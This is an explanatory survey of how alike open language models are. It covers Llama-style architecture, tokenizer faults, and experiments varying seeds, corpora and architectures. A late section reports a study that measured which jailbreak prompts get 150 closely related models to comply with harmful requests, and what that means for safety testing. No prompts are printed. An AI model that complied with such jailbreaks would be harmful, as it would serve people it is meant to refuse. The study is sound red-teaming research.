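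Corpora probably differ most in their coverage of rare facts. Every large corpus will contain widely known facts, even if the corpora share few documents. But a fact that appears on only three obscure pages could easily be in DCLM-Baseline and not in FineWeb-Edu, so a question about it might be hard only for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

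## The Llama-style architecture and shared tokenizers

Models trained on mostly different text can still have almost the same architecture. Since 2023, developers of open models have usually started from the design of Meta's first LLaMA model. Many also borrow a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

### One token's path through a block

A decoder-only transformer is a stack of blocks with the same layout. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 32 blocks. It represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts as a row in a lookup table, and every block adjusts it.

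Take the token "it" in the sentence "Open the valve until it hisses". Its vector h passes through two sub-layers in each block. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer then processes the vector on its own. Each sub-layer works on a normalised copy of h and adds its result to the original:

h ← h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h))

RMSNorm keeps the numbers at a steady scale by dividing each of them by their root mean square:

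RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ × hᵢ ÷ √((h₁² + … + h_d²) ÷ d + ε)

Here d is the length of the vector, g is a list of learned weights and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With every weight in g equal to 1, the vector (3, −4, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −1.6, 0, 0), and so does a vector ten times as large. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed omitting that step, on the hypothesis that only the rescaling mattered.

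The attention layer multiplies the normalised vector by three matrices to produce queries, keys and values. It does this in 32 parallel "heads", each with queries of 128 numbers. Within a head, the token at position m gets a score for the token at each position n up to its own:

score(m, n) = qₘ · kₙ ÷ √128

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. If a head gives "valve" most of the weight, the vector for "it" picks up information about the valve.

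Nothing in this calculation depends on how far apart the two words are. Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, fix this by treating each query and key as a set of number pairs and rotating every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021), which applies the method to speech, gives the formula for one pair in complex numbers. It is equivalent to:

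q · k = |q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

The angle between the query and the key before rotation is φ. The formula depends on position only through the distance m − n, so "valve" and "it" interact the same way wherever the sentence appears in the document. Each head has 64 pairs that rotate at different speeds. In Llama 3, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a full turn. Meta chose slower rotations than before to support longer texts.

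While generating text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this by making several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA* (2023), from researchers at Google, presents it as a compromise between giving every query head its own set and making all of them share one. Llama 3 8B has 8 sets for its 32 query heads, so it stores 65,536 numbers per token instead of 262,144. At two bytes per number, a text of 8,192 tokens takes about 1 gigabyte instead of 4.

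The feed-forward layer uses SwiGLU, which *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) writes in much this form:

FeedForward(x) = W₂ [Swish(W₁x) ⊗ W₃x], where Swish(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^−z)

W₁ and W₃ each expand the 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the two expanded lists number by number, so one list controls how much of the other gets through. W₂ then shrinks the product back to 4,096 numbers. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

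Meta built the Llama architecture from components already used in other models. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) credit GPT-3 for normalising before each sub-layer, Google's PaLM for SwiGLU and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo for rotary embeddings. Llama 3 8B adds grouped-query attention but otherwise differs little from the earlier Llama models. Meta attributes Llama 3's better performance mainly to better data and more training.

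### Counting the weights of Llama 3 8B

These dimensions determine the number of weights almost completely:

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| Two normalisations | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| One block | Sum of the above | 218,112,000 |
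| All blocks | 32 × 218,112,000 | 6,979,584,000 |
| Token tables for input and output | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
| Final normalisation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Whole model | | 8,030,261,248 |

The vocabulary has 128,000 ordinary tokens and 256 reserved for special purposes, such as marking the end of a text. About 70% of the weights are in the feed-forward layers, 17% in attention and 13% in the two token tables. RoPE has no weights because its angles are fixed.

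### Small changes to a standard block

Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* covers the main open models one at a time. Many differ from Llama 3 in only a few details. Two models in the table below use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single feed-forward layer with many feed-forward layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

| Model | Developer | Main differences from the Llama 3 block |
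|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | Also normalises queries and keys |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | No rotary embeddings in every fourth layer |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | Normalises before and after each sub-layer; GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU; five layers in six cover only the last 1,024 tokens |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | Normalises after each sub-layer, and also queries and keys; some layers cover only nearby tokens |
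| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Mixture of experts; every second layer covers only nearby tokens |
| Grok 2.5 | xAI | Mixture of experts, with eight large ones |

All six were publicly released in 2025. Since then, the attention layer has changed much more than the rest of the block. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) catalogues 59 releases from 14 model families, up to September 22, 2026, and classifies 58 of them. Of the classified releases, none of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 mix different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. The survey concludes that attention is diversifying rather than converging on one type.

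That count does not show that most new models are radically different. A model counts as mixed if it alternates between layers that cover the whole text and layers that cover only nearby tokens, though both kinds of layer can use grouped-query attention. The survey also leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward layers, where RMSNorm and SwiGLU remain common.

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts attention designs in a larger gallery of 138 models. Grouped-query attention or a close relative appears in 96 of them. Only four, including GPT-2, use the original form, in which every head has its own keys and values. A model can count in several categories, so the 96 include some that use grouped-query attention in only a quarter of their layers. Both collections are hand-picked, and a gallery of architectures may over-represent unusual ones.

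### DeepSeek-V3 as a second template

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It keeps the general Llama layout but saves computation, partly by using a mixture of experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, and a small component called a router picks 8 of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. As a result, each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

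V3 compresses the attention keys and values into a shorter vector, stores that vector, and expands it when needed. DeepSeek calls this multi-head latent attention. According to Raschka, it performed slightly better than ordinary attention in DeepSeek's own tests, while grouped-query attention performed worse.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) has the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3, but with more experts, fewer attention heads and about a trillion weights. Mistral Large 3, released later that year, has half as many experts as V3, each twice as large. Because Mistral used its own tokenizer, Raschka thinks it probably trained the model from scratch instead of starting from DeepSeek's weights. A network's input and output token tables only work with the vocabulary they were trained on, so a new vocabulary is some evidence of a new training run, though a developer could replace the tables and keep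 the other weights.

Other developers have continued to borrow from DeepSeek. In late 2025, DeepSeek introduced a form of sparse attention in which a small extra component selects which earlier tokens to attend to. Raschka lists 13 models from other developers that use the method, including Mistral Large 4, Tencent's Hy4, several GLM models from China's Z.ai and the Russian GigaChat 4. By then, DeepSeek had moved to another design for V4.

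### Hybrids with recurrent layers

A bigger departure replaces most attention layers with recurrent ones. Attention stores something for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. For Mamba-2, one widely used type, the update is:

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + bₜuₜᵀ

H is a table of numbers that summarises the text so far. The current token determines how much of the old table to keep (a), what to add (u) and where to add it (b). H stays the same size even after a million tokens, but the model can no longer go back to a particular earlier token, because all of them have been combined in the same table.

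*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes Nvidia's hybrid models. Nvidia counts each sub-layer as a layer, so the 8-billion-weight version has 52 layers, of which 4 are attention, 24 are Mamba-2 and 24 are feed-forward. It has no position embeddings and uses a simpler feed-forward function than SwiGLU, but it keeps RMSNorm and grouped-query attention. With long inputs, Nvidia's hybrids generated text up to three times as fast as transformers of similar size.

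Developers keep a few attention layers, probably because purely recurrent models are poor at retrieving details from earlier in the text. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models a few people's birth years scattered among 500 unrelated tokens and then asked for one of the years. Every recurrent model did worse than the transformers of the same size, even when it matched or beat them on standard benchmarks.

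*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* compares eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026. Five have recurrent layers, and only one, K2-Horizon, uses plain grouped-query attention throughout. But some of the new designs are similar to each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3 both have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash differs greatly from Llama 3, but its 34 recurrent layers are of the type that Moonshot developed for Kimi, and its 11 attention layers use a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention.

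Developers also reverse architectural changes. MiniMax used recurrent layers in M1 and then returned to full attention for M2. According to Raschka, its team said the recurrent layers, which need less compute, worked on ordinary prompts but were less accurate in reasoning and long exchanges. MiniMax-M3 has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

### What is known about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so surveys like these cover only part of the market. Some developers of closed models have also released open ones, which give some hints about the closed designs. Grok 2.5 provides the best evidence, because xAI had used it as its main commercial model before releasing the weights, and its design was fairly standard. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use familiar parts, but Raschka considers them purpose-built for open release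 and not copies of GPT-4. It is reasonable to guess that the leading closed models are also transformers with some of these modifications, but how closely they resemble one another is unknown.

### Why developers copy

The best-supported reason to copy an existing architecture is that most proposed improvements don't help. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested 19 published changes to a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion weights in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens, and trained the unmodified model with three different seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance.

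On the average of 12 benchmarks, seven changes made no detectable difference, six seemed to help and six seemed to hurt. Only two improvements remained after a correction for the number of changes tested, and the larger was 0.9 percentage points. With the other change, training broke down at 3 billion weights on all three seeds. Swapping SwiGLU for GeGLU made almost no difference, so SwiGLU's popularity may owe more to its early use in PaLM and LLaMA than to any advantage.

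Some bad changes are also hard to spot. One version replaced the softmax in the attention layer with a different function. Its error at predicting text was only 2.4% higher than the original's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. A developer who watched only the prediction error might not have noticed the lower benchmark average until after paying for a full training run.

The comparison favours the standard design because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each change. They largely used the settings of Touvron and colleagues, including the 2,000 warm-up steps. A new design that needs different settings will look worse than it is. Developers face the same problem in practice, since the known settings are all for the established architecture.

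Allen-Zhu did tune the settings, and his results were less favorable to the Llama design. He added "Canon layers", which mix a little of the previous three tokens' vectors into each token's vector. With them, an 8-billion-weight Llama-style model needed about 30% less training text to reach the same score on MMLU. He could see such gains only in large experiments. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, about what a university can afford, well-tuned architectures performed almost the same. Training one 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens cost roughly $100,000, and he trained 64 models of various sizes. Few groups can pay for experiments like these, and without their results the standard block is the obvious choice.

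The Llama-style architecture is also the obvious baseline. A developer who tests new data on a well-known architecture can more easily compare the results with other people's.

Software also gives developers a reason to use common designs. Programs that run models for users, such as the open-source vLLM, contain code written for those designs, and an unusual layer may run slowly until someone writes code for it. Allen-Zhu built his Canon layers from a standard operation partly because vLLM already supported it. For Qwen3, Alibaba dropped the expert that handles every token. Junyang Lin, one of the model's developers, told Raschka that the team had not found a large enough benefit from the expert and worried that it would make the model harder to run efficiently.

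### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The token "it" reached the first block as a number, its position in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Most of the tokenizers discussed here build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, the repeated merging of frequent pairs. Suppose the sample text contains "heat" five times, "heater" three times, "water" four times and "her" twice. Starting from single letters, the program makes these merges first:

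| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 12 | at |
| 2 | h + e | 10 | he |
| 3 | he + at | 8 | heat |
| 4 | e + r | 7 | er |

If it stops there, "heat" is a single token, "heater" is heat + er, and "water" is w + at + er. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. It splits "theater" into t + heat + er, although the word is unrelated to "heat".

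Real vocabularies come from far larger samples and tens or hundreds of thousands of merges. Most start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any character. The software is largely interchangeable. In the machine learning library Keras, for example, Llama 3's tokenizer has the same functionality as GPT-2's and differs only in its vocabulary and merges.

### Borrowed vocabularies

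Olmo 3 is far from the only model with a vocabulary from another laboratory. These are some of the most reused ones:

| Vocabulary | Made by | Also used, sometimes with changes, in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, about 50,000 tokens | OpenAI | GPT-J, Meta's OPT, Microsoft's Phi-2 |
| GPT-NeoX, about 50,000 | EleutherAI | Pythia, the first OLMo, DCLM-7B |
| cl100k, about 100,000 | OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Llama 3, Qwen up to Qwen3, Phi-4, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 |
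| Llama 3, about 128,000 | Meta | SmolLM3 |
| Mistral NeMo, about 131,000 | Mistral | Apertus |

OpenAI keeps GPT-4's architecture secret, but it published the tokenizer in the tiktoken software library. Meta had trained its own 32,000-token vocabulary for the first LLaMA. For Llama 3, it combined 100,000 tokens from tiktoken with 28,000 new ones for languages other than English. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 3* describes the result as similar to GPT-4's tokenizer. With the larger vocabulary, an average token covers 3.94 characters of English instead of 3.17, so the same text takes about 20% fewer tokens.

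DeepSeek, Google and Mistral train their own tokenizers. Tokenizers trained on English web text still share many merges, and common English words are single tokens in all of them. The vocabularies differ more in rare words, programming code and other languages.

### Faults that come with a tokenizer

A vocabulary can contain tokens that a model never properly learns. Each token's vector starts out random and improves when the token occurs in the training text. If the text used to build the tokenizer contained strings that the pretraining corpus lacks, the vectors for those tokens stay close to meaningless.

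The best-known undertrained token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, which is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in 2023 that GPT-3 models could not repeat it, and that one answered "distribute" when asked to. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched many open models for undertrained tokens and found this one in both GPT-J and Phi-2. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on the Pile, while Microsoft trained Phi-2 largely on model-written text and selected web pages, but both models have the fault because they share a vocabulary.

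Merging can also create undertrained tokens. To build a token for a long word, the program first has to build tokens for its parts, and some parts rarely occur alone. The GPT-NeoX vocabulary contains "affidav", which is almost always followed by "it", so the tokenizer uses "affidavit" instead. Land and Bartolo found "affidav" undertrained in both GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. These two models also share a corpus, so the tokenizer may not be the only cause.

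A model with another vocabulary would split the Reddit name into several ordinary pieces and could probably repeat it. A second model with a different tokenizer is therefore a useful check for this kind of fault, but choosing a model from another company may not be enough if both companies use cl100k. The fault has little practical effect because people rarely type these strings.

Numbers are a more common problem. Touvron and colleagues split all numbers into single digits, and Gemma and Qwen do the same. GPT-4 and Llama 3 cut them into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. Here is what the two possible directions do to 7654 + 3218 = 10872:

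| Direction of grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 765, 4 | 321, 8 | 108, 72 |
| From the right | 7, 654 | 3, 218 | 10, 872 |

Grouping from the right lines up the thousands and the hundreds, as people do on paper. With grouping from the left, they don't line up, because the "765" stands for 7,650 but the "108" in the answer stands for 10,800. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right by putting commas in the numbers, and the models became much better at addition. The gap in accuracy between the two groupings was smaller for the stronger model. Without the commas, the models' mistakes followed regular patterns, so models that group digits in the same way could make similar arithmetic mistakes even if they learned from different text. A model that rewrites the numbers before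 adding them can largely avoid the problem.

Models with unrelated vocabularies can still share some difficulties, because nearly all tokenizers group letters into larger units. A model asked how many times the letter "a" occurs in "radiator" receives one or a few tokens rather than eight letters, so it must have learned each token's spelling from other text. Changing the tokenizer only changes which words are affected. Spelling the word out first usually helps, because each letter then becomes its own token.

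## What changes when only the seed, the corpus or the architecture is varied

Two models from different developers usually differ in corpus, tokenizer, architecture and seed, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Some researchers have trained families of models in which only one of these changes. Most of these models have 1 billion weights or fewer, because every comparison takes several complete pretraining runs.

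### Ten seeds for one recipe

Pythia is a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times. They kept the text, code and settings the same and changed only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the order and grouping of the documents.

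At each size, the ten runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The only exceptions were two of the 410-million-weight runs, whose prediction error spiked during training. The runs agreed much less on individual questions. To measure this, the team compared each run's answers with those of one reference run, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

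A κ of 1 means two runs always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. κ peaked near 0.7 after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question has four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs choose the same option 62.5% of the time.

Cohen's κ counts matching right answers as well as matching wrong ones, so it doesn't measure error agreement alone. Models this small also have to guess on many questions. Stronger models would probably agree more, if only because they would be right more often.

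*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order, using models with 300 million weights trained on 200 million tokens of text. The researchers trained five models for each kind of randomness and measured the final loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
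| Only starting weights | 0.0076 |
| Only data order | 0.0072 |

Varying either source alone produces about 90% of the full variation. If the two sources added up independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105, which is higher than the observed value. Any small difference at the start seems to be enough to change the course of training.

Runs that separate later stay more alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, took small, partly trained models and continued each several times, with the remaining text in a different order. They measured disagreement by how much the loss fell when they combined the models' predictions. Compared with fully separate runs, the loss of disagreement was roughly:

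share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

By this formula, sharing the first tenth of training reduces the disagreement between two runs by 31%. Sharing the first half reduces it by 63%, and sharing the first nine tenths reduces it by 82%.

### A common path through training

Separately trained models learn things in much the same order. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained a transformer and two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV, on OpenWebText. They used six seeds for each architecture, and for a given seed, all three models saw the same text at the same step. They also analysed existing transformers, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile.

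They tested every model on words in sentences that were not in its training data, and found three phases:

1. The model's predictions come to follow word frequency, so a common word like "the" gets a high probability almost anywhere.
2. The preceding few words become more important. After "turn the radiator", the model now favours words that often follow that phrase.
3. The influence of both factors changes more slowly and begins to level off.

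All the models went through these phases in the same order, though at different steps. Early in training, three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities a model gave to different words. The measures were the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and how close its meaning was to the rest of the sentence. Even at the end of training, they explained at least half of the variation.

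From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from the three newly trained architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher, across both architectures and seeds. Some of this correlation is unsurprising because some words are easy for any model to predict. The new models also had only 130 to 169 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so they had not learned most of the abilities people want from language models.

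Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs can drift apart while all of them improve. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds and measured the difference between two runs' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the two runs give to token w, and the sum covers every possible next token. D is zero if the predictions are identical.

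Between steps 16 and 256, the runs quickly became more alike, because all of them were learning word frequencies. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest hardly did.

The remaining differences were greatest for rare tokens and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained runs agreed less than they had before training. Corpora probably also differ most in the rare facts they contain, so a second model is most likely to give a different answer on obscure subjects, though that answer may not be right.

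### How the corpus affects average performance

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied the corpus, tokenizer and architecture. They trained Llama-style and Mamba models with about 420 million weights on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. Including some public models, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

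For each checkpoint, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from one training setup fell along a curve of this form:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^a + E_test

E_text and E_test are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus can reach on the two kinds of data. The researchers fitted K and a to the checkpoints. They then changed one ingredient, trained new models and checked whether the new models fell on the fitted curve.

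Changing the model's size, the length of the passages it trained on or the optimizer settings made almost no difference. A new tokenizer or a switch from Llama to Mamba usually moved the points only slightly, while a new corpus moved them onto a clearly different curve. So if a Llama-style model and a Mamba model learn from the same corpus and reach the same loss on general text, they should have similar test losses. These are some of the losses after about 8 billion tokens of training, where lower is better:

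| Corpus | MMLU, Llama | MMLU, Mamba | HellaSwag, Llama | HellaSwag, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.24 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| C4 | 5.33 | 5.04 | 2.95 | 2.94 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.46 | 4.51 | 3.26 | 3.23 |

FineWeb-Edu was by far the best corpus for MMLU's academic questions, and C4 was slightly better for HellaSwag's everyday situations. On each test, the three corpora ranked in the same order for both architectures.

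Some of the FineWeb team's public models did not fit the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because these models use the same token table for input and output, but they did not test this. Fitting the curve also doesn't mean that a model does well on the test. On the harder ARC questions, Mamba models followed the curve but never beat random guessing.

These losses are all averages over many questions, so two models with the same average can still have high losses on different questions. The researchers leave open whether their models behave alike in other ways.

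### What a change of architecture does

Other experiments have found differences between architectures that don't show up in average scores. Allen-Zhu trained his 64 models on the same selection of text from Nemotron-CC. At 8 billion weights, the plain Llama-style model averaged 66.9 on 13 standard benchmarks, and three recurrent designs without his added Canon layers averaged 67.3 to 68.0.

The two kinds of model differed much more on the birth-year test than on the benchmarks. One 8-billion-weight recurrent model had a slightly higher benchmark average than a Llama-style model (67.9 against 67.1, both with Canon layers). But when Allen-Zhu scattered the birth years among 2,000 unrelated tokens, the recurrent model gave the right year 68.2% of the time and the Llama-style model 98.2%.

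Almost every model failed a slightly harder test, whatever its architecture. The test gave the birth years of three people, then named three more and matched each to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of a person in the second group without writing out any reasoning. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time, and nearly all the models scored within 5 points of that. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%. Larger models might learn this skill, but at these sizes a different architecture would not have helped much.

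*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3 7B with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. The two models have closely matched data, tokenizers and training recipes. On average, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 4% more probability when it was part of a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more when it was part of a function word, such as "of".

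The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared when the next token continued a long passage repeated from earlier in the text. Attention can look up the earlier passage and copy it, so the transformer was already good at predicting these tokens. The hybrid was better at tracking which attribute belonged to which person in a test with two people, while the transformer was better at closing brackets opened earlier.

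Similar differences appeared between smaller models with 1 billion weights. Late in training, a transformer and a purely recurrent model had roughly equal average loss. But when the next token completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model gave it 10% to 18% less probability.

Li and Merrill had only one run of each model, so some differences on individual tokens may be due to chance. The broad pattern probably isn't, because the contrast between opening and closing brackets appeared in every kind of prose, code and markup they tested. Switching from attention to recurrence can therefore change which tokens are hard to predict. But most leading open models keep at least some attention layers, so two of them are unlikely to differ as much as a transformer and a purely recurrent model do.

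### The refusals of 150 models

The closest test of whether separate training makes models fail on different items uses the DataDecide models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models with the same architecture on 25 versions and mixtures of Dolma, C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. For each of these data recipes, they trained three models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using a different seed each time.

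A recipe that gave better average performance than another in models with 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion weights about 80% of the time. For some recipes, accuracy on most tests also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) turned these base models into assistants that refuse harmful requests. They gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse.

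The study calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. The measure resembles ρ, except that each item has a failure rate instead of a single 0 or 1. With only 20 responses per prompt, even identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the study corrected for this noise.

They measured shared failure in two other ways. First, they compared the two models' failure rates on the tenth of prompts where the first model failed most. Second, they took the prompts on which one model failed at least 90% of the time and counted how many the other model also failed that often.

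| What the two models share | Correlation | Second model's failure rate on the first model's worst tenth, relative to the first | Shared prompts with at least 90% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Comparing separate pretraining runs instead of copies of one base model lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, copies of one base model were the most alike and models from different recipes the least. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on smaller models trained on DCLM-Baseline and again found that copies of one base model were far more alike than separate runs.

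A model's failures were distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Using the failure rates of one post-trained copy from each run as a reference, the researchers matched all 75 other copies to the correct run. With only 50 random prompts, they still found the right run 98% of the time. It was much harder to identify a model's data recipe when its run was not among the references, and they succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

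A safety tester might want to know which kind of prompt is most dangerous for a model. About 1,200 of the prompts fall into 91 groups. The most dangerous group was the same in 67% of cases for two copies of one base model, but in only 27% for two separate runs of one recipe. A developer who repeats a pretraining run therefore can't assume that the old test results still apply.

The recipe had a larger effect on how often a model failed overall. It accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the post-training examples. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

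Chang and colleagues used another model to identify refusals, and it missed many of them. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which the researchers revised to 28% after an audit. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand to check whether these errors had distorted the comparison. Copies of one base model were still clearly more alike than separate runs, though the gap was somewhat smaller than with the automatic labels.

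### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed. The starting weights and data order were identical, but the hardware and software differed. Graphics processors can also add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. These small differences can grow over many training steps.

After post-training, models from the three runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average. Models from runs using the same recipe but different seeds correlated at 0.814, and copies of one base model correlated at 0.985. So repeating a run with the same seed produced a model nearly as different as one with a new seed.

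Two further models each took either the starting weights or the data order from one run and the rest from another. Pairs that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, the same as pairs that shared only the data order. Pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. The close similarity between two copies of a base model therefore comes from the finished pretraining run they share, not from the seed.

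### Why the corpus can matter both more and less than the run

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the corpus matters more than almost anything else, while Chang and colleagues found that it matters less than the particular training run. The results are compatible because the first concerns averages over many items and the second concerns which items a model fails on.

A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose that a model's failure rate on a prompt is the sum of four parts:

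failure rate = common difficulty + recipe effect + run effect + post-training order effect

If these parts are independent and all models' failure rates vary by similar amounts, the correlation between two models equals the share of the variation that comes from the parts they have in common. The three correlations then give a rough estimate of each part:

| Part | Calculation | Share of variation across prompts |
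|---|---|---|
| Difficulty common to all the models | 0.779 | 78% |
| Data recipe | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17% |
| Order of post-training examples | 1 − 0.984 | 2% |

The common difficulty is the largest part, but it is the same for all models, so it can't explain why one fails more often than another. The recipe has a small effect on each prompt, but it probably shifts the failure rate in the same direction on many prompts, so the effect adds up in the average. The run's effects are larger, but they raise the failure rate on some prompts and lower it on others, so they mostly cancel out. This would explain why the recipe accounts for about half of the variation in overall failure rates but only 3% of the variation across prompts.

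For someone who relies on two models, the common part matters most. It is the uneven difficulty that, in Eckhardt and Lee's model, makes separately built systems fail together. Suppose that two models each fail 28% of the time on average, and that their failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. Then:

P(both fail) = 0.28² + correlation × 0.3²

| Pair | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one base model | 16.7% |
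| Separate runs on one recipe | 15.1% |
| Separate runs on different recipes | 14.9% |
| Independent failures | 7.8% |

Replacing a copy with a model from a different run and recipe removes only about a fifth of the excess over the independent case. The standard deviation is invented, but this fraction holds whatever its value.

That fraction could be quite different for models from different companies. All 150 models share an architecture and learned to refuse from the same post-training examples. Those examples may account for much of the common difficulty. Switching all the models on one recipe to other public safety data left the gap between copies and separate runs almost unchanged, but the researchers did not compare models trained on different safety data.

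The 25 recipes are closely related too. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, and several recipes filter DCLM-Baseline more strictly or mix it with Dolma. A corpus that shares little text with the others might change the results much more.

The results for refusals may also not apply to other kinds of failure. A model learns when to refuse mainly in post-training, but it learns most facts in pretraining. If a fact is missing from the corpus, another run on the same corpus won't supply it, but training on a different corpus might. So the corpus probably matters more for factual questions than it did for refusals.

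### Whether larger models would differ more

Few researchers can afford to repeat these experiments with larger models. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers trained ten models, each with 7 billion weights and the Llama 2 architecture, on the same data mix. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 hours of graphics processor time.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead looked for trends across smaller models. They divided the average loss of several models into the part that pooling their predictions removes and the part that remains:

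average loss − E = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

E is the loss even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The first bracket measures disagreement between the models, and the second measures the error they share. In the DataDecide models trained on C4, disagreement shrank in proportion to N^−0.162 and shared error in proportion to N^−0.240, where N is the number of weights. Models ten times larger would have 31% less disagreement and 42% less shared error.

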